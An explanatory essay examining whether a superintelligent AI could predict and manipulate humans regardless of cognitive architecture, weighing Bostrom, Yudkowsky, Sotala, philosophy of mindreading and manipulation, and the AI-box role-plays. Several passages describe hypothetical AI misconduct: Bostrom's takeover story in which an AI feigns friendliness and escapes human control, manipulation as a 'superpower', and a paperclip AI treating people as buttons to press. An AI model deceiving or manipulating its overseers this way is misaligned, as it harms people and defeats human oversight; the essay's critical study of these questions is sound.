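# Can a much more capable agent model and manipulate less capable minds, whatever their cognitive architecture?

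## What the premise claims

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Writers who expect such a system to be dangerous often rely on the premise that it could work out what people will do and get them to do what it wants, even if its own mind worked nothing like theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" a superintelligence might have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building one would end in human extinction. *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025) explains that they see intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. People are part of the world, so a system that did both well enough would presumably predict and steer people too.

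That "presumably" needs an argument. People seem to understand one another partly because they are alike, and a machine may not be like them. Its cognitive architecture (the basic organisation of a mind, including how its parts represent things and learn) could share little with the brain's. Such a machine might be a better engineer than any human and still fail to notice that a colleague is joking. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, expected humans and AI systems to find each other hard to model until the AI built itself special modules for the job.

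There are three competing views of the premise. On the capability view, an agent with enough general capability can model and manipulate any less capable mind. On the similarity view, modelling a mind well depends on sharing much of its architecture. On the limits view, control over other minds increases little with intelligence, or soon reaches a limit. The premise combines several claims, some of which are much easier to believe than others.

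### Prediction, steering and emulation

Prediction here means saying in advance, better than chance, what a mind will believe, choose or do. A chess player predicts when she studies her opponent's games and expects him to answer her king's pawn with the Sicilian Defence. A standard way to grade her is by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the move he plays. AI researchers reward systems in the same way when training them to predict, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book. Black has 20 legal replies to the king's pawn, so someone who knows nothing and gives each the same probability scores ln(1/20), or about −3.0. If the player gives the Sicilian 60% and her opponent plays it, she scores about −0.5. If he plays a move to which she gave 1%, she scores −4.6, less than someone who knows nothing would.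 Predicting better than chance means averaging above −3.0 over many such games.

Steering means choosing inputs that move another mind's beliefs or actions towards a target, with or without understanding that mind. For example, an owner can train a dog to sit by giving it a biscuit each time it does, without knowing what goes on in its brain.

Emulating a mind means running a copy of its workings detailed enough to behave as that mind would. The usual example, which nobody has yet built, is a computer that simulates one person's brain in enough detail to answer questions as that person would.

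None of these abilities guarantees either of the others. A spectator can predict both players' moves from a record of their past games, without influencing either player or copying anyone's brain. The dog's owner steers without emulating anything and barely predicts either, since the owner could have tried whistles, frowns and biscuits at random and kept whatever worked. By the end the owner can predict that a biscuit will produce a sit, but only after finding this out by trial and error. That forecast covers one response to one input, and doesn't help predict what the dog will do when a cat walks past.

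Being able to emulate a mind doesn't guarantee being able to predict or steer it. A copy that runs at a tenth of the original's speed gives its answer after the original has already acted, and even a fast copy is of limited use for prediction to someone who doesn't know what the original is about to see and hear. Steering can fail even with a perfect copy. Someone could test a million arguments for handing over a password on a perfect copy of a bank clerk, and the copy might refuse every time. The tester would learn a great deal about the clerk without finding an argument that works.

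Prediction and steering improve each other. Anyone with a good predictive model of a person can test messages on it before sending one, which is why the capability view tends to treat the two abilities together. But evidence of one ability doesn't establish the other without further argument. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds measures steering, and one in which a model guesses people's survey answers measures prediction.

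### How much control?

The premise also varies in strength. The weakest version is *some influence over some people*, meaning that some messages make some people more likely to take some actions. Every advertiser has this much influence. Suppose a message goes to a million people and raises the share who do something from 1% to 1.1%. That is a thousand extra people, which could matter a lot in an election but be no use to someone who needs a particular guard to open a door.

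The guard example requires *reliable influence over chosen people*. The person and the action are fixed in advance, and the manipulator must find a message, or a series of them, that gets that person to take that action with high probability, say nine times out of ten.

The strongest claim, *control of anyone through any channel*, is that for every person, action and means of contact, even a few lines of text, the system can find an input that will make the person take that action. This implies reliable influence over chosen people, which in turn implies some influence over some people. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, but evidence for the weakest is easily mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

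The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) draws a related distinction between ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips, nagging, flattery and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), and the "global" manipulation discussed in debates about free will. Global manipulation reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, and philosophers usually imagine it happening by extraordinary means such as direct neurological engineering or supernatural intervention. A system that could control anyone through any channel would have something close to the power of global manipulation while using only the tools of ordinary manipulation. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising are the familiar examples of tools that might give such power, but according to the same entry, their effectiveness is "almost certainly wildly exaggerated" in the popular imagination.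 The entry also cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power over consumers. This doesn't rule out stronger techniques that no human has found, but it does mean that anyone who asserts the strongest claim can't point to a human precedent for it.

A superintelligence would probably be a better manipulator than any human, because by definition it exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and manipulation is cognitive work. But it could still fall well short of reliably influencing the people it chooses if the best human manipulators fail most of the time and the task leaves little room for improvement.

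### Whose architecture?

The phrase "regardless of architecture" can apply to the modeller or to the mind being modelled. On the first reading, any sufficiently capable mind can model people, however it is built. On the second, a sufficiently capable system can model any less capable mind, whether a person's, an octopus's or another AI's. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, perhaps every powerful learner with enough data about humans learns to model them well, but no system can do the same for a solitary animal that leaves few records.

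Evidence from today's systems covers only a small part of the premise. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so when one predicts people well, that is good evidence about machines with long exposure to human thought, but much weaker evidence about a machine that learned mainly from, say, physics experiments. The minds being modeled or manipulated are also nearly always human. That may be enough for arguments about risk to humanity, but it leaves the claim about *any* less capable mind largely untested.

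### How people understand each other

Humans are the best-studied modellers of human minds. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "mindreading" for the ability to represent other people's mental states, reason about them and respond to them. They have long disagreed about how humans do this, and the two main accounts have very different implications for a machine.

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed the simulation account in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its best-known defender. On this account, people use their own minds as a stand-in for the minds of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess opponent. To guess her next move, a player imagines being in her position, with her beliefs and goals. He feeds these pretend states into his own decision-making mechanism, which runs "off-line",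 without producing any action. He then attributes the resulting pretend decision to her. Goldman adds a step before the attribution, in which the player introspects the pretend state and recognises what kind of state it is; Gordon thinks people can do without it. In both versions, the player needs no general knowledge of how decisions work, because he can use his own decision-making mechanism.

On the theory account, by contrast, people apply generalisations about minds, mostly without being aware of it. A typical generalisation is that someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Alison Gopnik and others think that children arrive at such principles much as scientists do, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) recounts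 that, on this view, most children add the idea of a false belief to their theory at around the age of four. Other defenders of the account think that the core of the theory is innate.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from the aeroplane's specifications and aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and see what it does. Simulation requires little information, since the simulator doesn't even have to build a model; his own mind serves as one. But keeping his own preferences out of the simulation takes effort, so simulation theorists predict that people will often make egocentric errors, attributing to others what they themselves would think or want. Someone who finds candidate A the obvious choice may expect an acquaintance to vote for A as well, and correct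 himself only when he remembers how differently the acquaintance talks and lives.

An objection by Daniel Dennett shows what this means for a machine. Dennett pointed out that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman conceded that a theory must guide the simulation when a system simulates something radically different from itself. But they replied that when it simulates something relevantly similar, it can simply run a similar process in itself. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* also limits the method to modeling "beings that reason the way we do".

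So if a machine's architecture is truly alien, even simulation theorists would expect it to understand other minds through theory. Nothing in their account rules that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a character who relies on theory in this way, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner. Most people picture a yellow banana by reusing their visual system, but Rosanna produces her mental image from detailed knowledge of vision and enormous reasoning power. The example is meant to help define simulation (her image doesn't count as one), and a thought experiment can't establish that anyone could do what she does. Still, she illustrates fairly well what the capability view expects of a superintelligence. Proponents of the similarity view doubt that the theory could ever be good enough.

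Human mindreaders may not have the advantage everywhere, either. Many researchers now favour hybrid accounts, and Heal's confines simulation to rational transitions between thoughts. On her account, a human can work out by simulation that someone who wants sushi, and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, will ring the restaurant. But the human needs information about a drug to work out what it will do to that person's state of mind, as any other mindreader would. If Heal is right, being human helps least where an influence works on people by merely causal means rather than through their reasons, as some manipulation does.

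Dennett's version of the theory account assumes the least about a system's architecture. He holds that people take an "intentional stance" toward a system, treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, because this gives quick predictions for many kinds of systems, whatever is inside them. Dennett accepts that these predictions are rough. That matters little in everyday life, but it matters more to someone who needs a particular guard to open a particular door.

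### Manipulation without intention

The argument so far has used "manipulation" loosely, for steering a person in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning. Some philosophers doubt that a machine can do this at all. The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors explain the problem in plain language in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), which draws on their paper *Manipulative Machines*. Most philosophers who work on manipulation, they write, think that a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something, while showing too little concern for the target as an agent, but algorithms don't seem to have intentions.

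Pepp and her co-authors offer an invented case against the idea that the real manipulators are the people who build the algorithms. An engineer at Instagram writes an algorithm meant to show users videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users of all political views extreme-right videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. Someone or something seems to have manipulated these users, but the engineer didn't intend to manipulate them.

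Pepp and her co-authors don't require intention for manipulation. They require that the influence bypass a person's rational decision-making, and that its tendency to do so be part of why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm meets both conditions, since it shows insurrection videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The second condition rules out accidental influence. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, is at dinner when he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but hasn't manipulated him, because this effect doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

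The added condition suits machine learning well, since training keeps whatever behaviour scores highly, but it may still be too broad. If a manufacturer adjusts the flavour of its crisps by trial and error until people can't stop eating them, the flavour seems to meet both conditions, yet few people would say that the crisps manipulate anyone. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the person they influence, so they can manipulate unintentionally. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he focuses on the victim and argues that technology can manipulate people because it can enable an injustice that explains their behaviour.

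If Pepp and her co-authors are right, a system can manipulate people without intentions or any model of their minds, because their conditions for manipulation concern only a behaviour's effects and the reason it persists. A machine too alien to understand people might therefore still manipulate them. The worry about intentions applies mainly to systems like the Instagram algorithm. A superintelligence that made plans about particular people would probably have intentions in the sense the usual definition requires.

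## The view that greater capability is enough

Defenders of the capability view accept that humans understand one another partly because they are alike, but they think there are other ways to understand a person. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom are the best-known defenders, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton holds a similar view. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes his prediction that AI systems will become emotionally smarter than people and therefore better at manipulating them.

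Some of the resistance to this view may come from the word "intelligence". In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) argues that the word makes people think of Einstein, or of a starving professor with an IQ of 160, so they picture a superintelligence that excels at chess and mathematics but is no better than anyone else at handling people. He replies that social skills are cognitive too, since they "reside in the brain, not the liver", and that chimpanzees lack the intelligence to run companies. He adds that it would still be a mistake to think of the diplomat Otto von Bismarck instead of Einstein, because both men are very close to a village idiot on a scale that runs from amoebas to humans.

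This is a good reason to include social skill among the things a more capable system might do better. But the chimpanzee example doesn't support the capability view over the similarity view. A chimpanzee is less capable than the people it would have to manage and has a different kind of mind, and either fact could explain why it would make a poor chief executive. Defenders of the capability view therefore need arguments that separate these two explanations, and they have four.

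### People are part of the world

The simplest argument follows from the picture of intelligence as prediction and steering:

1. A capable enough general learner can learn to predict any part of the world that follows regular patterns and leaves evidence of them.
2. People are part of the world. Their behaviour follows such patterns, and they leave a great deal of evidence.
3. So a capable enough general learner can learn to predict people.

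Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this reasoning in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another online supplement to their book. They write that a system good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. They therefore reject the story in which an AI carries out its task and wipes out humanity without ever noticing that people wanted something else.

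Biology makes the premise about people more plausible. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Then only (1/2)^10 of the population, or 1 person in 1,024, has the complete adaptation. A further gene that depends on it would almost never be useful, so evolution can't build on it. Yudkowsky concludes that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal within a sexually reproducing species, even though individuals differ in detail. He uses this to explain why humans can understand each other by imagining themselves in another's place, but it also helps an outside observer. Most of what a system learns from the letters and arguments of a million people will also apply to the next person.

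The same reasoning gives much less support to the claim about *any* less capable mind. Yudkowsky himself says that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia, so a system that had learned to predict one AI might have to start again with the next. He also cites a theorem that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it performs a given function, even multiplication. Engineers can build chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting people better than chance, which is far easier than proving what an arbitrary program will do. But it does mean that generality alone isn't enough, and that the argument also depends on the mind being regular and well documented.

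Humans are both, so the argument makes it likely that a superintelligence could predict people to some degree. It doesn't establish how well, because some of what people do may depend on details that no observer can get. It also doesn't establish that a superintelligence could steer people, since even with a perfect model of someone, it may find no message that works, as with the bank clerk.

### A different kind of mind can do the same work

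In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever be champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. He said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In February 1996 he played an early version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In the first game it offered him a pawn with no forced way to win it back, and Kasparov later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that a computer couldn't see the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. He lost that game but won the match, then lost a second match against Deep Blue in 1997.

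*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* explains that Deep Blue judged each chess position by a fairly simple formula and used almost all of its computing power to look further ahead. It had no intuitive sense of pawn structure, but it looked far enough ahead that the long-term consequences of a loose pawn formation affected its choice of move. It also had no wish to win, whereas a human player who lost that wish would probably stop winning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting a machine to fail because it lacks such human parts to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it contains no blood.

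The argument for this view has two premises. The first is that a task can have more than one solution, so a system that lacks the human method may still have the ability. The second is that understanding people is such a task. The conclusion is that a machine could understand people without empathy or any other part of the human method. Deep Blue is good evidence for the first premise. For the second, the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to Bostrom's ideas for lay readers, gives the example of "charming sociopaths", who win friends and followers although they lack normal human emotions. But sociopaths share nearly all the rest of the human mind, so they show at most that one part of it is unnecessary for understanding people.

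Deep Blue's win is little evidence about whether a machine can understand people, because it beat Kasparov without understanding him. After the 1996 match, Kasparov wrote that his biggest advantage may have been that he could work out the computer's priorities and adjust his play, while the computer couldn't do the same to him. Nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's account suggests that it had learned to do so by the following year. It didn't need to, because the rules of chess determine which positions can follow from each move, and a program can assume that its opponent will choose a strong reply. No such rules determine what a person may say when asked for a password, or how he will feel about it afterwards. To search through conversations as Deep Blue searched through moves, a machine would first need a good model of the person it was talking to, and the question is whether an alien machine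 could have one.

Later chess programs also suggest that Kasparov was partly right. Stockfish, one of today's strongest, combines search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, much as human intuition does. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it plays worse without the network, and far worse without the search. By analogy, something like empathy could help a system understand people better, even if it isn't necessary.

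### Bostrom's superpowers

A system that lacked social skill might be able to build it. Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he describes six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online group that read the book together, summarises what each would be for:

| Superpower | Uses in a takeover |
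|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, getting people to act as it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
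| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a superpower in manipulation would have to be better at it than all the advertising agencies, political campaigns, confidence tricksters and intelligence services on Earth put together, so being able to outtalk the world's best negotiator wouldn't necessarily be enough.

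Bostrom doesn't expect an AI to start with all six. He allows that AI systems may have very different skill profiles from one another, but thinks that some skills can produce the rest. Notes that the Productivity Readers blog published in 2020 on *Superintelligence* quote his claim that, for a system intelligent enough to learn, all other intellectual abilities are within its "indirect reach". For social skill, the argument goes as follows:

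1. A system that is very good at AI research can design AI systems with abilities it lacks, and can add them to itself.
2. Social skill is an ability that an AI system can have.
3. So a system that is very good at AI research can give itself social skill.

In Bostrom's takeover story, researchers first build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. Once the AI does most of this work, its intelligence grows rapidly, and it may acquire any superpowers it still lacks. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control before it acts openly. On this account, the AI needs skill with people mainly in the secret phase, when its developers could still shut it down.

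Of the four arguments, this one weakens the similarity view most. Even if modelling a person well requires a mind that resembles a person's, a system that was good enough at AI research could build a component that resembles one, in the extreme case by emulating a human brain. The requirement would delay such a system but not necessarily stop it. The special modules that Sotala expected an AI to build would be components of this kind.

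The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI able to design an ability can also acquire it. An AI researcher who wants a better chess program can let it play millions of games against itself overnight, and the rules determine who won. An AI trying to become more persuasive would need to know how people respond. It could learn a great deal from existing records, but to test a new approach it would have to try it on someone or rely on an already accurate model of people. Trials on real people take place at human speed and may attract attention. An AI that was good at research could probably go from poor to good social skill this way. To exceed the social skill of the rest of civilisation combined, it would have to find techniques that don't appear in any record, and being good at designing AI systems doesn't guarantee that such techniques exist.

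### The stronger mind sees further

The remaining argument has two premises, that a stronger mind can foresee what a weaker one will do and that a weaker mind can't foresee what a stronger one will do. If both are true, a superintelligence could anticipate people's defences, but people couldn't anticipate its attacks.

Chess shows why a weaker mind can't predict everything a stronger one will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play those moves herself, and would then be just as strong. But the weaker player can still predict the result. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't guess which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. In the same way, a person might be sure that a superintelligence would get what it wanted without having any idea how.

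People also have a particular handicap, because putting themselves in another's place works poorly for minds unlike their own. Yudkowsky cites experiments by Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many things at once, but described him as doing one thing at a time when they retold stories about him. Other subjects made the same mistake, though less often, about a fictional superintelligent computer called Uncomp.

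The premise about the stronger mind doesn't follow from any of this. A grandmaster beats a beginner nearly every time but may have no idea which blunder the beginner will make next. He wins because he can exploit whatever mistake the beginner makes. Greater capability often removes the need to predict someone, which is a different advantage from being able to predict them.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* supports the asymmetry by comparing humans with lions. Humans keep lions in zoos and hunt them for sport, and no lion can comprehend how. A superintelligence might have the same kind of advantage over people. But humans control lions mostly with fences, guns and tranquillisers, which require very little knowledge of a lion's thoughts. The *FAQ* concedes that a single human without tools would lose to a pack of lions, but replies that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation and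 technology to work with. Having those resources would make a superintelligence powerful, but this only indirectly supports the claim that it could model human minds.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts even that a superintelligence would be as powerful relative to humans as humans are relative to mice, which is what Bostrom expects. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control the mouse's life, and Davis asks of superintelligence and humans, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

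### The AI-box role-plays

If weaker minds can't foresee what stronger ones will do, people have little basis for saying that no AI could ever talk them into something. Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this in 2002. Some people he argued with had proposed keeping a powerful AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. He claimed that an AI much smarter than a human could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". They answered that a gatekeeper could always say no.

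Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. He and the gatekeeper would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper hadn't agreed to release the AI by the end. Gatekeepers could decide in advance to refuse, and could refuse for any reason or none. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same that July, with $20 at stake.

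For these two games, the players had agreed only on the minimum time and on secrecy. Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules, and says he had already followed those for the AI player. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately, so tricking them into typing the right words doesn't count. The gatekeeper may drop out of character but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

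Yudkowsky describes three later games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. By then people were offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars, such as $5,000 if he could convince them. He won the first game, lost the other two and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His overall record was three wins in five games.

The wins count against the claim that a person can simply keep saying no. At least three people gave in although they were free to refuse for the full two hours, and two of them had told Yudkowsky that they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The games are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Without transcripts, nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether the same thing would have worked on a guard with a real AI to contain. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read what happened and declare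 that it wouldn't have worked on them. His reason is understandable, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the sceptics would be right.

Because humans play both roles, the games could understate or overstate a real AI's chances. A human playing the AI has only human abilities, so a superintelligence might do better. But a gatekeeper who gives in loses only a small bet or, in the later games, some money he can afford, and knows that nothing dangerous will escape. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse. There were also only five games, with Yudkowsky as the persuader in all of them, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

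### Is the premise true by definition?

The *Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which covers nearly every field of cognitive work. If those fields include understanding and influencing people, the premise seems true by definition, and no experiment with Deep Blue or a gatekeeper could support or weaken it. But a definition can't show that anyone will build a superintelligence.

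The definition also implies less than the argument for danger usually assumes. A system could greatly exceed every individual human at persuasion and still fall short of Bostrom's superpower, which requires it to exceed the rest of civilisation combined. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his argument for a university seminar, includes the even stronger premise that the AI has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on Earth, humans included, under its control. This needs to be a separate premise, as it is in the reconstruction, because it doesn't follow from being better than humans at everything.

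Suppose that a company builds a system that is far better than any human at chemistry, programming and AI research but no better than an average person at judging what others will do. If its social weakness covers enough fields, it isn't strictly a superintelligence, but it might still be very dangerous, whatever we call it. The important question is therefore whether the systems people actually build will be superhuman socially as well as technically. Hinton addresses this only in passing, when he predicts that AI systems will be better at manipulating people because they will be emotionally smarter, "which they will be".

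A defender of the capability view can reply that it rests on the lack of a good reason to treat social skill as an exception, rather than on the definition. The *Superintelligence FAQ* says that people imagine AI systems as "nerdy humans", although persuasion is "still a skill" and a sufficiently capable mind could presumably learn it like any other. On this view, developers could build a system that excels at chemistry and programming but is weak with people, but it would be unlikely to stay that way because it could use its talent for AI research to remedy the weakness.

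This is a good reply, but it turns a claim about words into a forecast. The forecast assumes that the system would use its talent in this way. Yudkowsky's own chapter calls that kind of leap the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a city-sized cheesecake, but it doesn't follow that it would want to. The defender has an answer here, because influence over people, unlike a giant cheesecake, would help with almost any goal. The forecast also assumes that the system would have enough access to people, or to records of them, and enough time before anyone intervened. Those conditions depend partly on its developers, who could notice that a system built for chemistry had begun to practise persuasion.

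## The view that understanding a mind depends on resembling it

On the similarity view, it wouldn't be surprising if a system excelled at chemistry but was weak with people, since its architecture might be nothing like theirs. Kaj Sotala made the case in a single paragraph in 2010 and expanded it in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). The expanded argument runs roughly as follows:

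1. For human ancestors, a great deal depended on cooperating with other people and not being exploited by them. Nobody can observe beliefs or motives directly, so humans probably evolved many faculties for inferring them from subtle cues.
2. Human ancestors never had to model nonhuman minds to the same extent, so these faculties treat any mind as if it were human.
3. When people use intuition to predict a mind that doesn't reason or behave like a human's, they therefore start from false assumptions.
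4. An AI that isn't modelled on humans may start without any efficient model of human behaviour, so at first it may misread people too.

People have a model of other minds that is wrong for machines, whereas the AI in step 4 has no good model of people, so it would have a lot to learn but few wrong assumptions to correct. Sotala also considers uploads, which are human minds copied into software. He expects uploads that modify themselves to fail to understand ordinary people, presumably because they would still expect others to think as they do.

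### Do people misread unlike minds?

Sotala's main evidence for step 3 comes from *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), which reports experiments on ideas of God by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Yudkowsky cites the same experiments. In a questionnaire, 17 of 18 university students agreed that God, if he exists, can do several mental tasks at once. The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy whose leg is trapped between rocks in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world. "Before long" God pushes a rock aside and the boy escapes. The students then had to say whether the story had included various pieces of information, such as that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. Many students thought the story had said this, though it hadn't. They got only 38.8% of such questions right,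 which is worse than guessing, but 86.2% of the questions about ordinary facts.

In a second experiment, Barrett and Keil varied the main character of the stories and gave 81 students printed copies and as much time as they wanted. The table shows each group's accuracy on the questions about human limits as a percentage of its accuracy on the ordinary questions.

| Main character | Relative accuracy |
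|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, after a request to think of him as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | 62.2% |
| God, after a questionnaire about his abilities | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings, with written descriptions of their abilities | 92.5% |

Asking students to think of God as radically different had no significant effect, which supports Sotala's remark that people humanise other minds even when told not to. But the students who read about the invented beings made hardly any of these mistakes. They had an accurate description of an unlike mind and time to consult it. This counts against a strong form of the similarity view, since even humans can apparently set their usual assumptions aside in these conditions.

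The religion scholar Peter Westh, in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts* (2011), argues that the wording of the stories prompted many of the mistakes. In the story about the boy, the key sentence begins "Though God was answering another prayer", which implies that the other prayer was an obstacle. It would be an obstacle only if God had to deal with one prayer at a time, so a competent reader may infer that he does. Westh also points out that some of the limits in the experiments, such as being in one place, apply to physical objects as much as to minds. A student who thinks of God as being in one place may be misapplying everyday physics rather than misreading a mind. Physics probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because participants in later studies in *Attributes of God* (2016) gave God human psychological properties significantly more often than bodily ones.

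The experiments give fairly good evidence that people tend to humanise minds unlike their own, but they don't measure how badly this would affect someone who dealt with such a mind every day. The students were remembering fictional characters. They never had to predict what a real agent would do, so they couldn't learn from being wrong.

Sotala also suggests that people may assume others resemble them personally because they model others with some of the same brain systems they use to think about themselves. He cites *The self and social cognition* (2007), a review of brain research by Uddin, Iacoboni and colleagues. It describes "mirror neurons" in macaques, some of which fire both when a monkey breaks a peanut and when it sees someone else break one. The human brain areas thought to contain such neurons also become active when people recognise their own faces. A second network, along the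 midline of the brain, is involved both when people judge their own personalities and when they think about other people's mental states.

Uddin and colleagues propose that the mirror areas help people understand physical actions, and speculate that the midline areas simulate attitudes in a similar way. They also note a lack of evidence linking mirror neurons to more abstract reasoning about minds. We would expect the overlap if people used themselves as models of others, but also if the same brain areas handled thoughts about any person, including oneself, so we can't tell from the overlap which explanation is right.

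Sotala also cites George Loewenstein's *Hot-Cold Empathy Gaps and Medical Decision Making* (2005), which observes that people in a calm state often overestimate how much self-control they will have in an aroused or emotional one. For example, a man who has just finished lunch may be sure he will refuse the cake at a party that evening. Sotala concludes that even a fairly mild difference between two minds can lead to wrong predictions.

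That seems right, but it creates a problem for the similarity view. The man after lunch has the same cognitive architecture as the man at the party, yet predicts him badly. A baker who had supplied a hundred parties might predict better from the sales figures alone. Sharing an architecture evidently isn't enough for accurate prediction, and in this case it may not be the most useful thing to have.

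### How the advantage could pass to the AI

Sotala doesn't expect the AI's handicap to last, because the AI could build itself special modules for modelling humans. In 2010 he wrote that the difficulty would "likely be mutual at first". The 2012 paper makes the more cautious claim that the disadvantage is symmetrical "to some extent".

Sotala thinks such modules would help because any set of observations fits infinitely many explanations, too many for a completely general learner to consider. A mind therefore needs some predisposition to process the information in a useful way. Psychologists have proposed that humans have modules for recognising faces, detecting cheaters and understanding other minds, among other things. A digital mind could build its own modules by making thousands or millions of copies of itself, trying a different change on each and keeping the changes that worked. Sotala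 also imagines a communication module that would simulate how listeners with different concepts might interpret a message, then add whatever was needed to rule out the wrong interpretations.

People would also be learning about AI systems, but Sotala thinks they may fall behind if digital minds can easily modify themselves. For example, people might need a year to learn how an AI negotiates, while the AI redesigns itself every three months. Some of what they learned would be out of date by the end of the year. Human brains change far more slowly, so most of what the AI learned about people in that year would still be useful.

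This argument depends on self-modification being easy, and Sotala gives reasons why it might not be. Intelligence may be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, which could make improving a mind slow and difficult. To test a million copies, the AI would also need some way to tell which of them understands people best, so it would face the same shortage of feedback as an AI that wanted to practise persuasion.

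Even if the AI wins this race, it may not understand people well. It could be far ahead simply because it changes so quickly that its human opponents understand it badly, and that wouldn't make them any easier to predict.

### Putting oneself in another's place

Yudkowsky agrees with the similarity view about humans, though not about machines. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009, Read the Sequences), he argues that brains are too complex for humans to understand the way they understand gravity or a car. Someone building a theory of the brain from scratch, by observing the whole and its parts, couldn't think of good hypotheses within a lifetime. He thinks people manage without a theory by using their own brains as stand-ins for other people's, much as the simulation account describes.

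This method fails when the person using it overlooks differences between the two minds. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* gives the example of old pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the illustrators had no theory of why an insect-like alien would find a woman attractive, but imagined being the alien, still found her attractive, and saw nothing odd in that.

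Yudkowsky thinks that humans depend on putting themselves into another person's state to understand them because they can't write new code to run in their own brains. A computer can move its processing power between tasks, so an AI could model a person separately, using different algorithms from its own, without entering that person's state. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. While it still needs people's cooperation, it models how they will react and does whatever makes them feel favourable towards it, including displaying a smile. It doesn't feel happy when they do, and it treats them as machines with buttons to press.

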